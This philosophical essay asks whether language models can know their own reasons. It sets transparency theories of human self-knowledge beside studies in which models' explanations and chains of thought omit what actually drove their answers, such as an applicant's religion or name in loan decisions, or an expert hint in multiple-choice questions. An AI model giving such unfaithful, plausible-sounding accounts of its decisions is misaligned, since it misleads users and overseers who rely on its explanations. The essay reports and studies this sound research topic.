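# Can an AI System Know Its Own Reasons Without Causal Access to Its Computation?

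## What it means to know one's own reasons, and how a language model explains itself

Self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mental states, such as sensations, thoughts, beliefs, wants and intentions. Knowledge of one's own reasons is the part of it that a person uses to answer the question "why?". Someone who has decided to sell a car can normally say why, and other people normally take their word for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers hold that self-knowledge is more secure than knowledge of the outside world, and that people get at least some of it by a method that each can use only on themselves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also answer the question "why?" fluently and immediately. Whether their answers express knowledge depends on how the models produce them and on what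 knowing one's reasons requires.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. The model recommends refusing one, and when a clerk asks why, it replies that the applicant's income is too low for the amount requested. The clerk resubmits the application with only the applicant's name changed, and the model recommends approval. The clerk repeats both versions many times and the pattern holds, so chance does not explain it.

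### Reasons and causes

The low income is a good reason to refuse, if the figures support it. A good reason, which philosophers usually call a "normative reason", is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief or an action, whether or not it moved anyone. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone in fact believed or acted. The same consideration can be both, but need not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but she introduces it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

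Some things explain an action without being reasons in either sense. A headache may make a clerk stricter, but it doesn't count for or against any applicant, and the clerk doesn't take it as grounds for refusing anyone. The applicant's name in the loan example is at least not a good reason, since it has no bearing on whether the applicant will repay. It might still be a bad motivating reason, if something in the model treats the name as a mark against the applicant, as a prejudiced clerk would. Or it might work like the headache and change the outcome without being treated as a consideration. The clerk's experiment does not show which of these is happening. The simpler reading, that the name is a cause but not a reason, is enough for most purposes here.

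The experiment leaves open whether the income also mattered. If the applicant had earned twice as much, the model might have recommended approval under either name. In that case both income and name affected the recommendation, and "the income is too low" is true but incomplete. It doesn't explain why one application failed and the other passed, because the income was the same in both. To find out whether the income mattered, the clerk would have to vary it too.

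Real models do something close to what the example describes. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on loan, hiring and university admission decisions, changing one attribute of an application at a time. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, rejected one and approved the other. Its reasoning for the rejection presented the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while its reasoning for the approval presented the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither explanation cited religion. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. Another model, QwQ-32B, approved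 applicants with minority-sounding names 2.2 points more often. Effects of this size change the decision in only a few applications in a hundred, so the loan example is more clear-cut than real cases.

Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" proposes that the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the action. Many philosophers of the time held that a reason explains an action by making sense of it, by placing it in a familiar pattern, and that causes are irrelevant. Davidson agreed that reasons make sense of actions. On his account, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. But a person can have such a reason and perform the action without doing it for that reason. Suppose two human clerks both want to avoid bad loans, both believe that an applicant earns too little, and both refuse the loan.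 One refuses because of the income. The other refuses out of dislike for the applicant and would have found some other ground had the income been higher. Both clerks have an attitude and a belief that would justify the refusal, but on Davidson's proposal these caused the refusal only in the first clerk's case.

In the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Speaks (2004) remarks that the argument's main support is the lack of a real alternative, since talk of patterns and contexts fits both clerks equally well. Causation is also not sufficient. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope, and who is so unnerved by this thought that his grip loosens. The want and the belief cause the loosening, yet he did not let go intentionally. The cause has to operate in the right way, and that has proved hard to define. But these difficulties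 don't undermine the negative half of the argument, which is the half that matters for explanations. A list of considerations that support a refusal, however good, does not establish which of them produced it.

Davidson's view also raises a puzzle. People usually state their reasons without consulting evidence or observing themselves. If a reason is a cause, they somehow know a causal fact without investigating it in the usual way. Davidson answered that not all knowledge of causes has to come from induction, and allowed that people sometimes get their own motives wrong. Speaks thinks this does nothing to make the knowledge intelligible. That seems right, because Davidson's answer shows that such knowledge is possible but doesn't explain how people get it.

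Davidson was writing about agents with beliefs and desires, and it is disputed whether language models have either. A weaker version of the distinction still applies to them. In this weaker sense, a consideration in the application, such as the income, is the model's motivating reason if it helped determine the recommendation through its bearing on whether to lend.

### From application to answer to explanation

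A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the loan application into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At each layer an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and further operations transform the result. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) abbreviates the whole process as

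$$x \to h \to y,$$

where $x$ is the input text, $h$ the activations and $y$ the output text. At the last position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token and appends it to the text, and another pass of computation begins for the next one. A reply of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred passes.

For a loan decision the crucial pass can be a single one. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, restricted a model to two possible outputs, A for approval and B for denial, so that its decision came down to the sign of

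$$M = \mathrm{score}(A) - \mathrm{score}(B).$$

The model computes both scores at the final position, so anything that affects the decision, such as credit score, income or name, has to reach that position through the layers. Researchers gave Gemma-3-12B, an open model with 48 layers, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or of white Americans. Neither approval rates nor the margins $M$ differed between the two groups, but the difference between paired applications in the model's activations grew from layer to layer. When the researchers added multiples of the average difference back into the middle layers, nearly all decisions flipped, but only when they pushed in one of the two directions, and which direction worked varied between models. The model therefore carried information about the name that could change its decisions but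 did not affect approvals in ordinary operation, so finding information in a model's activations does not show that its answer depended on it.

Many models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they give the answer. Each token of this text becomes input to later passes, so the text can be one of the causes of the answer, which an explanation written afterward cannot be. The chain of thought may still leave out other causes. The omissions that Arcuschin and colleagues counted were from chains of thought.

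Now the clerk asks why. The software appends the question to the transcript, which already holds the application and the recommendation, and the model runs a new series of passes over the whole. In symbols, it draws an explanation $E$ from the distribution

$$P(E \mid x, y, q),$$

where $q$ is the clerk's question. Nothing in this expression singles out whatever produced $y$. "The income is too low" may be a likely continuation simply because it is a sensible thing to offer in defence of a refusal, and it would be just as likely if a human had typed the refusal into the transcript. An answer to "why?" that the model reaches in this manner, from what supports the recommendation and not from the process behind it, is a task-grounded explanation.

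In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) concludes that all explanations by language models are of this kind. The model produces an explanation by running again, predicting one token after another, and if the new run has no information about the earlier one, the explanation cannot reflect it. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give the same argument as their first reason for doubting such explanations. The inference is valid, but its condition is not strictly met when the explanation is given in the same conversation.

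To avoid repeating work, the software stores intermediate results for every token it has processed in a key-value cache, which attention uses in every later pass. When the model writes its explanation, partial results from the position where it settled on refusal are therefore still available. However, a later pass can use at a given layer only what earlier positions had computed by that depth, so anything the model worked out in its last layers becomes available when little computation is left to use it. If the clerk starts a new conversation and pastes in only the recommendation, the stored results are gone. And when the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the pick leaves no record beyond the token itself. If the odds were 55 to 45 in favor of refusal, nothing further inside the model explains why the pick was a refusal rather than an approval.

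Models can use these stored results when they report on themselves, but only erratically. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to insert a concept, such as "death" or "truth", while it processed the opening of a conversation. They then removed the alteration and asked the model whether anyone had inserted a concept. The visible text was the same with or without an insertion, so only the stored activations could affect the answer. With a plain question, the insertion raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt included a document explaining how such access might work, the insertion raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. In a larger Llama model, the same document made detection worse. An inserted concept is not a reason for an answer, however. The remaining difficulty,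 as Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?*, is that nothing guarantees that the computation behind an explanation uses the representation that drove the decision.

### What "without causal access" can mean

The claim that a model explains itself without causal access to its computation can be read in at least three ways, which have quite different implications.

On the most damaging reading, the report does not depend on the state that drove the answer. The clerk would hear "the income is too low" whether the income, the name or a stray formatting mark had produced the refusal. Such a report lacks what *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls "grounding", which means that the description would have changed to match if the internal state had been different. Reports without grounding can still be true. A model may correctly describe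 itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it learned to say so in training and not because it inspected itself.

Causal access, in the sense that matters here, means that the internal state that tipped the decision, $s$, influences the explanation, $E$, while the visible text stays fixed. Without this condition, $s$ would still affect $E$ through the answer, $s \to y \to E$, since a model that has just refused will explain a refusal. The name can also affect the explanation directly, because it remains in the transcript that later passes process. Neither route gives the model anything that an outsider with the transcript would lack. Lindsey therefore requires that the influence be internal and not run through the model's own earlier output, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues adopt a similar causal definition of introspection from Comsa and Shanahan.

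The phrase can also describe a report that meets that condition but still falls short, because the report depends on the state but the model does not represent the state as its own. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it more likely to say "love". It begins "I am thinking about", as anyone would given the question, and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The sentence is accurate and causally dependent on the state, but before the word came out the model had no representation of itself as thinking about love. In the loan case, the activations that carry the name might make the explanation harsher, so that it says "unreliable" where the other applicant would have been called "borderline". An analyst could detect that influence by comparing many explanations, but the model would be no better informed about why it refused the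 loan.

Lindsey therefore requires a "metacognitive representation", meaning that the model must internally represent the state as one it is in, and grants that the experiments give only indirect evidence of this. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets the same condition and describes internal components that control whether a model reports a disturbance and where the model locates it. It is debatable whether knowing one's reasons requires such a representation, and some theories of human self-knowledge would imply that it does not.

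The last reading is the weakest. A report may capture the reason but not the mechanism that implements it. "I refused because of the income" could be true, and could depend in the right way on the role income played, even if the model can't name any of the neurons involved. *Me, Myself, and $\pi$* (2026) makes a related distinction between policy introspection, which concerns how the model responds to inputs, and mechanistic introspection, which also involves its parameters. Whether the model would have approved the application under another name is a question about its policy, and the model can answer it correctly without knowing its parameters. Researchers do also train models to report on the lower level, as in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, where the task is to state the activation of a particular neuron at a particular token.

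No human could do the equivalent, because people have no inner awareness of the neurons that carry out their decisions. As Sarkar also points out, people's explanations of one another's behaviour rarely mention neurology, yet work well enough. If self-knowledge required knowing the mechanism, nobody would have any. So only the other two failings could put machines in a worse position than people: a report that does not depend on what drove the answer, or one that depends on it blindly.

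A model's explanations will not reveal which of these problems it has. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards to explain their choice, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth in 6.4 per cent. The computation that produced the explanations may never have used the expert's opinion, or it may have used it without naming it. The transcripts would be the same in either case, so Eftekharizadeh goes on to ask what evidence from inside a model would distinguish the two.

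### Confabulation and faithfulness

In psychology, confabulation is a sincere or fluent explanation of one's own conduct that is not based on what produced the conduct. Such explanations are often false, but they are not intended to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson presented in 1977, in which people said they preferred one product for its quality, although all the products were identical and its position in the display had apparently determined their choice. The model's explanation about income would also be confabulation if the name determined its answer.

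Computer scientists distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, or how well it agrees with human reasoning, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the decision. In the loan example, "The income is too low" is highly plausible, but "The applicant has the wrong sort of name" would be more faithful, even though most readers would find it bizarre coming from a bank's software. Plausibility can also make an unfaithful explanation harder to catch. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. A clerk who had seen only the first application would have had no reason to try a second name, because the explanation about income seemed sound.

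An explanation can be both faithful and confabulated, because faithfulness concerns whether it is correct and confabulation concerns how it was produced. Suppose a model explains every loan refusal by saying "the income is too low", and income really did decide nine refusals in ten. Nine in ten of its explanations are then faithful, even though the model consulted nothing to produce any of them. A test that only compares stated reasons with actual causes would give it a score of 90 per cent. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li also requires that a model's account of its decisions change when training changes what those decisions respond to. The model with the stock answer would fail this requirement if it were retrained to decide on credit history, because it would still cite income.

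## Theories on which we know our reasons by considering the question itself

If reasons are causes, as Davidson proposed, it is puzzling that people can state their reasons without investigating themselves. According to one family of theories, people do this by considering whatever the belief or action is about. They thereby learn what they think and, on some versions, why they think it. Most of these theories began as accounts of how people know what they believe, and the accounts of how they know their reasons borrow heavily from those earlier accounts.

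### Evans's observation

These theories start from a remark by Gareth Evans in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Evans writes that to answer whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he must attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as he would to answer whether there will be one. He thinks about governments and armies rather than himself. Philosophers call this the transparency method, because the thinker looks through the belief to the part of the world it concerns.

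Suppose a loan officer, Ines, has read an application and concluded that the applicant will default. A colleague asks whether she thinks he will. Ines thinks about the applicant, whose income is low for the amount he wants, and says yes. She doesn't review her own behaviour or look for a feeling of conviction.

Evans overstated the point a little. Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020) observe in *Eyes Directed Outward* that a person can also answer that she has never thought about the matter and has no view, which she can know without looking outward. Even the weaker claim, that people *can* settle a question about their own minds by settling one about the world, is odd. The colleague asked about Ines, but the applicant's income is evidence about the applicant, and many people default on loans without Ines having any opinion about them. In a passage that *The Puzzle of Transparency* quotes, the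 philosopher Richard Moran concedes that without an answer to this challenge, he would have no right to say what he believes about the weather by reflecting on the weather.

Philosophers have worked hard to find an answer, partly because the method would explain why self-knowledge is secure and why nobody else can reach it in the same way. According to *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025), transparency accounts have become some of the more promising explanations of both features over the last two decades.

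### Four explanations of why the method works

Alex Byrne's explanation is the simplest. In his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), he proposes that the thinker makes an inference, which follows what he calls the doxastic schema ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"):

$$\frac{p}{\text{I believe that } p}$$

Ines starts from "he will default" and infers "I believe that he will default". Byrne agrees that this is a terrible argument, since the premise neither entails the conclusion nor makes it likely. He defends the inference on the ground that nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing it. So if Ines draws the conclusion, it is true, even if the applicant goes on to repay the whole loan. In one of Byrne's examples, a man believes, on a fortune-teller's word, that he will meet a beautiful stranger. The belief is false and unjustified, but when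 he infers from it that he believes he will meet a beautiful stranger, he is right. Byrne calls the schema "strongly self-verifying" for this reason. The parallel inference from $p$ to "I know that $p$" lacks this feature, because people believe many things that they don't know.

A true belief can still be a lucky guess, so Byrne adds that beliefs formed this way are safe, meaning they could not easily have been false. Ines might lose her belief between premise and conclusion, but Byrne thinks this possibility is too remote to matter. The method works only in one's own case, because if Ines reasoned from "he will default" to "Tom believes that he will default", she would often be wrong about her colleague. Byrne also sees an advantage in the method's needing no inner sense or self-scanner, since Ines uses only abilities that she needs for knowing about other things. He grants that safety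 doesn't guarantee knowledge, but he holds that people do reason like this and that we should presume the results to be knowledge unless someone gives a compelling reason to think otherwise.

Jordi Fernández's account doesn't require the inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a single state can be the basis of two beliefs. When someone sees snow falling, her visual experience leads her to believe that it is snowing, and it can also directly support the belief that she believes it is snowing. Fernández calls this the bypass model because the second belief bypasses the first and rests on the first belief's grounds. In Ines's case, reading the figures leads her to expect a default and also supports her belief that she expects one. She has access to this basis, but it only tends to occur together with the belief she ascribes to herself. If Ines were tired and for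 once read the figures without drawing the conclusion, the bypass model would allow her to credit herself with a belief she didn't have, which can't happen on Byrne's account.

Moran thinks reliability is the wrong thing to look for. His condition, as he restates it in a reply to a critic, is that we answer a question about our present belief by considering the same reasons that would justify an answer to the corresponding question about the world. In 2003 he argued that we have a right to do this. We could not think rationally at all unless we had the right to assume that our reasons shape our attitudes, so we have that right. If Ines may assume that her belief about the applicant follows her reasons, she may find out what she believes by going through those reasons and seeing where they lead. In doing so she makes up her mind, and she knows her belief as the person who settles it. Moran's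 view is a form of agentialism, on which self-knowledge of beliefs and intentions rests on making up our minds for reasons and not on observing ourselves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two worries about Moran's argument. Lucy O'Brien objects that Ines would be justified only if she recognised that her reasons for expecting a default are also evidence that she expects one, and ordinary people don't reflect on deliberation in this way. The other worry applies to agentialism in general. A person usually knows something only if her belief depends on how things are, but agentialists appeal instead to her control over how things are. Even if I have to assume that my beliefs follow my reasons in order to think at all, my beliefs may not follow them.

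Matthew Boyle denies that there is any step from the world to the mind that needs justifying. To deliberate about whether the applicant will default, Ines has to be aware of whether she is treating the matter as settled or still open. So if she consciously believes that he will default, she is already tacitly aware of the matter as settled. Boyle holds that awareness of one's belief and seeing the world as a believer sees it are "two aspects of the same awareness". The awareness is not a second belief about the first one. When the colleague asks, Ines reflects and makes her tacit awareness explicit. According to *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Boyle argues that self-knowledge will stay mysterious as long as philosophers treat it as just another topic in the theory of knowledge. If he is right about what conscious belief involves, the puzzle disappears. But anyone who doubts that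 conscious belief brings this awareness with it will think he has assumed what he needed to explain.

### From what one believes to why

The colleague then asks why Ines thinks the applicant will default. The four explanations, as they stand, don't explain how she would know the answer, since she could know that she expects a default and be wrong about whether the income or her dislike of the man led her to expect it. Many philosophers who grant people special access to their beliefs deny them special access to their reasons. Sophie Keeling calls this denial "the Orthodoxy" and argues against it in her doctoral thesis, *Knowing Our Reasons* (2018), and in a series of papers.

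Keeling's (2019) central proposal, in *The transparency method and knowing our reasons*, is that people learn why they believe something by asking what good reasons there are for believing it. She defends it against an alternative she builds from a brief remark by Boyle. Boyle says that if I reason "P, so Q", I can normally know both that I believe Q and something about why. He says little about how this would help someone explain a belief formed some time ago. In Keeling's reconstruction, the person reconsiders the question. Ines asks herself again whether the applicant will default, reasons "his income is too low, so he will default", and cites the income as her reason. For an intention, the person would reconsider whether to do the action, so if the colleague asked why Ines intended to refuse the loan, she would reconsider whether to refuse it.

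The thesis gives three arguments that people don't learn their reasons by reconsidering the question. First, if they did, they would sometimes change their minds partway through, and the colleague who asked Ines why she expected a default would occasionally hear that she no longer did. That rarely happens. Second, reconsidering a question can produce a bare "yes". Ines might confirm to herself that the man will default without any reason coming to mind, and "yes, I think so" doesn't answer "why?". Third, reconsidering the question would be extra work, whereas psychologists have found that people tend to swap a hard question for an easier one. Keeling presents this as a claim about what people actually do, but her support comes from everyday conversation and general findings about mental shortcuts, not from studies of how people answer "why?".

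On Keeling's own account, Ines asks a narrower question. She takes her expectation of a default as given and asks what supports it. She thinks of the income, judges it to be a good reason, and tells her colleague that it is her reason. Because she is only looking for support, she isn't reconsidering the belief, and what she finds is the right kind of answer to "why?". She may have to consider some facts about herself. In Keeling's example, someone who intends to go to a seminar because it will be interesting takes into account that she enjoys seminars more than most people do. But she considers this as a reason for going, rather than studying her past behaviour for clues about what moves her.

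The method concerns the reasons for which someone holds an attitude now. Keeling says explicitly that we can't use it to learn why we originally formed the attitude.

Keeling argues that a search for good reasons will usually turn up the reason Ines actually has, because the considerations that come to mind first are usually the ones her belief is based on. If Ines consciously thought about the income when she formed the belief, it will be easy to recall. People also tend to base their beliefs on considerations they take to be weighty, and they reach for those same considerations when they want to justify themselves. Finally, a consideration that is active in someone's thinking is presumably easier to retrieve than one that isn't. Keeling acknowledges that this is an empirical matter.

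If she is right, people who use her method have some causal access to their reasons. Ines attends only to the applicant. But if his credit history had convinced her, it would have come to mind first, and she would have given a different answer. The method would work because of a causal connection that Ines doesn't know about and doesn't need to know about.

Keeling wants more than reliability, however. She thinks it should also be sensible, from Ines's own point of view, to go from "this is a good reason" to "this is my reason". The fullest version of her answer is in Keeling's 2021 paper, also titled *Knowing our Reasons*, and Kinakin (2024), in *Essays in the Philosophy of Motivation, Normativity, and Self-knowledge*, sets it out in detail before criticising it. For the low income to be Ines's motivating reason, two conditions must hold:

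1. Her belief that the income is low causally sustains her belief that the applicant will default.
2. She is disposed to take the low income to be a good reason for believing that he will default.

When Ines judges that the low income is a good reason, she satisfies the second condition and so partly makes the income her reason. She also has what O'Brien calls an agent's awareness of the judgement, the kind of awareness one has of something by doing it. Ines also believes, for instance, that she generally succeeds in determining her own reasons. Keeling thinks such background beliefs affect what the awareness is like, much as someone who knows about apples sees a Royal Gala where others see a round red object. Ines therefore experiences the low income as her reason, and this experience warrants her in saying that it is.

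According to Keeling, we also have an obligation to explain our beliefs by giving our reasons, and to know that these are our reasons. We expect this of each other, and would think something was wrong with Ines if she said "no reason" or started talking about her visual system. In *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, Keeling argues that people confabulate because they want to have met this obligation.

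### Reasons that a person could not recognise

Keeling defends a stronger claim in a later paper, *Believing for a Reason is (at Least) Nearly Self-Intimating* (Keeling, 2022). She argues that anyone who believes something for a reason, and has the necessary capacities, is in a position to form a justified true belief that this is their reason. A condition is self-intimating if anyone in it is always in a position to know that they are in it. Keeling says "nearly" because a justified true belief may fall short of knowledge.

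Keeling's argument has two premises. The first is that a person's motivating reason makes their belief intelligible to them, so that it doesn't seem to have come out of nowhere. The second is that a reason can do this only if the person is in a position to recognise it as theirs. Keeling supports the first premise with several cases. Clara reads in the newspaper that the president is in town. She thinks the article is good evidence, but somehow she doesn't come to believe it. That afternoon she acquires a reliable sixth sense that she knows nothing about, and it gives her the belief that the president is in town. If someone asks her why she believes this, she has no answer. Oscar has obsessive-compulsive disorder, which makes him believe that every table is dirty. One day his medication takes effect early, and the crumbs on a table really do help to sustain his belief that it is dirty, but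 he attributes the belief to his disorder as usual. Keeling holds that neither of them believes for a reason, even though Oscar takes the crumbs to be good evidence and they do help to sustain his belief. The two conditions above are therefore necessary on her view, but not sufficient.

The claim applies only to thinkers who can reason critically, can think about their own thoughts, and have concepts such as belief and reason. Most adults qualify. Infants and cats may believe things for reasons without being able to say or think that they do. The claim also allows for mistakes, since Keeling holds that people are always in a position to recognise the reasons they have, but can also credit themselves with reasons they don't have. Suppose that dislike actually causes Ines to expect a default, and that she has repressed it so thoroughly that she could never find out. Keeling would say that the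 dislike is a cause of her belief but not her reason for it. This protects the thesis from the counterexample, though Ines could still tell her colleague, falsely, that she believes it because of the income.

The accounts place quite different requirements on a thinker. In the first four rows of the table, $p$ is what the thinker believes. In the last two, $q$ is what she believes and $p$ is her reason for believing it.

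| Account | What the thinker must have or do | What is supposed to make the result knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Byrne | Believe $p$, have the concept of belief, and infer "I believe that $p$" from $p$ | She can't make the inference without having the belief, so the conclusion could not easily be false |
| Fernández | Be in a state that is a basis for believing $p$, and base "I believe that $p$" on the same state | She has access to the state, and it tends to go with the belief |
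| Moran | Think rationally, and settle whether $p$ by weighing reasons | She has a right to assume that her reasons shape her attitudes |
| Boyle | Consciously believe $p$, and be able to tell a settled question from an open one | Her awareness of the belief is part of consciously believing |
| Boyle's remark, as Keeling develops it | Reconsider whether $q$ is true, and conclude "$p$, so $q$" | Reasoning from $p$ to $q$ puts her in a position to know that $p$ is her reason |
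| Keeling | Judge that $p$ is a good reason for believing $q$, with the concepts of belief and reason, while the belief that $p$ in fact sustains the belief that $q$ | Her actual reasons tend to come to mind first, and she is aware of the judgement as settling her reason |

### Old beliefs and new ones

If Ines had not made up her mind before her colleague spoke, she might look at the file, conclude that the applicant will default, and report that she thinks so. Her report would be true by the time she made it, but her colleague would not learn from it what she had thought when he asked. Nishi Shah and David Velleman raised this objection to the transparency method in 2005. It also applies to people who already have a view, since thinking about the evidence can change it. Ines can't avoid the problem by resolving not to draw new conclusions, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy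 points out, she would already need to know which of her conclusions were old. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, concludes that people can learn from the method at most what they are judging at the moment, and not the standing beliefs they have when they aren't thinking about the matter.

Byrne thinks this objection rests on an uncharitable reading of Evans. People whose minds are made up remember the fact rather than going back to the evidence. Byrne recalls that Obama was born in Hawaii, then applies the schema as before to conclude that he believes it. He uses the same example against Moran, whose talk of making up one's mind seems to fit only cases where the mind isn't made up yet. Boyle has replied on Moran's behalf that an old belief remains open to revision, so a person who affirms it again is still making up her mind.

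The appeal to memory covers most ordinary beliefs, but perhaps not all. Conlan and colleagues describe a mother who is convinced that her son is innocent although he was caught stealing. She never investigated, so she has no result to remember, yet she can say at once what she believes. If she asked herself whether he is innocent and answered "yes", she would be consulting her own opinion, and describing this as looking at the world would be, in their words, "a sham".

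Degrees of confidence cause a similar problem. Ines may think a default is likely without quite believing that it will happen, and Byrne's schema doesn't cover her case. His 2018 book *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* adds rules for such cases, by which people judge how confident they are, or whether they have a view at all, from the quality of their evidence. Conlan and colleagues object that, unlike the original schema, neither rule guarantees a true answer.

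For beliefs, the problem of old and new is fairly contained, because people can still use the method to know what they think now. The problem is more serious for reasons, because people who ask "why?" are often asking about the past. If Ines turned down an application last month and the applicant asks why, he wants to know what moved her then. With Keeling's method, she can know what reasons she has for standing by the refusal today. Those may be the same reasons she had last month, but she would need memory or other evidence to know that.

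### An inference that looks unreasonable from the inside

Boyle's main objection to Byrne is that the inference could not seem reasonable to the person making it. Ines can see that the applicant's defaulting is no evidence about her own state of mind. If she draws a conclusion about her state of mind from it anyway, she seems to be reasoning badly, unless she has noticed that her conclusion is bound to be true. Markos Valaris adds that real inferences also work from suppositions. Ines can suppose that the applicant will default and infer that the bank would lose money, but she can't infer from the same supposition that she would believe the applicant will default.

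Conlan and colleagues consider two ways Byrne could drop the word "inference". He could say that people simply pass from the one belief to the other without treating the first as a reason. But then he has to explain why they do this, and the obvious explanation is a special mechanism for self-knowledge, which he wanted to avoid. Or he could say that people follow a rule for forming beliefs that isn't a rule of inference. But we don't form beliefs at will, and it is unclear what it would mean to follow a rule for believing something we have no evidence for.

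They also raise an objection that they call lethal if correct. The rule in Byrne's book is "If $p$, believe that you believe that $p$". Proxima Centauri either has more than two planets or it doesn't, so anyone who follows the rule should have a belief about what she believes on the subject. Nobody feels at fault for lacking one. If the rule covers only truths that the thinker has recognised, she has to keep track of what she has recognised, which already requires self-knowledge. The planet example seems right as a criticism of the rule as Byrne words it, but the objection to the restricted rule seems too strong, because a thinker has to believe a premise to reason from it but doesn't also have to keep a record of believing it.

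The other accounts avoid the objection to varying degrees. Fernández argues that a belief formed by the bypass method will seem reasonable to the person who has it. Boyle's view involves no inference, so there is none that could be unreasonable. *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* proposes that a single mental act is both the judgement that $p$ and the self-ascription of the belief, so this account has no transition to defend either.

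### Intentions

Belief is the clearest case for the transparency method, as Way notes in *Self-Knowledge and the Limits of Transparency* (2007). Baker points out in *Why Transparency Undermines Economy* that a person's beliefs are her picture of the world, so it is natural that she can find them by looking at the world. Intentions are not a picture of anything, and although Byrne thinks that his account extends to them, he calls them a particularly difficult case.

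A natural proposal is that Ines finds out what she intends by considering what to do. But she might conclude that refusing the loan is right and still intend to approve it, because the applicant is a friend. One response is to weaken the question, so that she considers what is good about an option rather than whether she should choose it. In Keeling's example, someone decides to buy a Bakewell tart because they are delicious, although she had one yesterday and knows that there is celery in the fridge. She sees something good about buying the tart without thinking that she should buy it, all things considered. The weaker question makes sense of her intention, but it also makes the intention harder to discover, since she can see something good about the celery as well. Sarah Paul instead responds that people know what they intend because they have decided to do it, or remember deciding, and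 deciding is normally enough for intending.

This problem affects Keeling's method less than the methods for finding out what one intends. Like Anscombe, who connected intentional action with the question "why?", Keeling starts from an action or intention that the person already knows about. If Ines knows that she intends to approve the loan, she can ask what reasons there are to approve it, and she may well think of friendship, even though she thinks that on balance she should refuse.

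### Good reasons that are not the person's reasons

Now suppose that Ines is like the clerk who refused a loan out of dislike, and would have expected a default even if the applicant's low income had been twice as high. If she asks herself what good reasons there are for expecting a default, she will find the low income and wrongly report it as her reason.

Kinakin argues that the case exposes a gap in Keeling's account. When Ines judges the income to be a good reason, she makes it true that she is disposed to treat it as one, and perhaps she is aware of doing so. But this concerns only the second of the two conditions. Her judgement doesn't make it true that the income sustains her belief, and nothing in the method makes her aware of whether it does. She knows what she takes to be a good reason for expecting a default, but she doesn't thereby know why she expects one.

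Keeling could answer that the causal condition only has to hold and Ines doesn't need to know that it does, since we don't usually require people to know that they know. Kinakin considers this reply and thinks it takes Keeling back to mere reliability, which she had wanted to improve on. But whether people are reliable on this point is what is in dispute, and he thinks the experiments on confabulation suggest they aren't. He also suspects that the background beliefs in Keeling's account do more than affect what an experience is like. If Ines relies on the belief that she generally succeeds in determining her reasons, that belief seems to be part of her justification, and her knowledge is inferential after all. He sketches an alternative in which she makes the inference openly. She judges that the income is a good reason, assumes that what she judges to be good reasons usually cause her beliefs,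 and concludes that the income is her reason.

Keeling gives two reasons to think such mistakes are less common than they might seem. First, reasons can be very general. Someone who believes that a vase is valuable because it looks valuable is right to give that as her reason, even if she couldn't say which features gave her that impression. Second, a bias can lie behind a reason without replacing it. In Keeling's example, she takes a cat's leaving her lap as a sign that he dislikes her, perhaps only because she is prone to think that everyone dislikes her. But she wouldn't have formed the belief if he had stayed, so his leaving is still her reason. Similarly, if Ines's dislike leads her to treat as decisive an income that she would have overlooked in someone else, she is right to cite the income. This reply helps only where the consideration Ines names made a difference, so it doesn't cover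 the case where she would have expected a default anyway.

I think Kinakin is right that judging something to be a good reason can't by itself tell anyone that it is operative, so Keeling's account depends on her claim about which considerations come to mind first. Her own example of Clara suggests that the method is also incomplete. Clara remembers the newspaper article and thinks it is good evidence that the president is in town. If she answered "why do you believe that?" by asking what good reasons there were, she would cite the article. In Keeling's description she has no answer, which seems natural, but then Clara must have some other way of telling that the article isn't why she believes it.

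## Theories on which we infer our reasons, and the experiments on people

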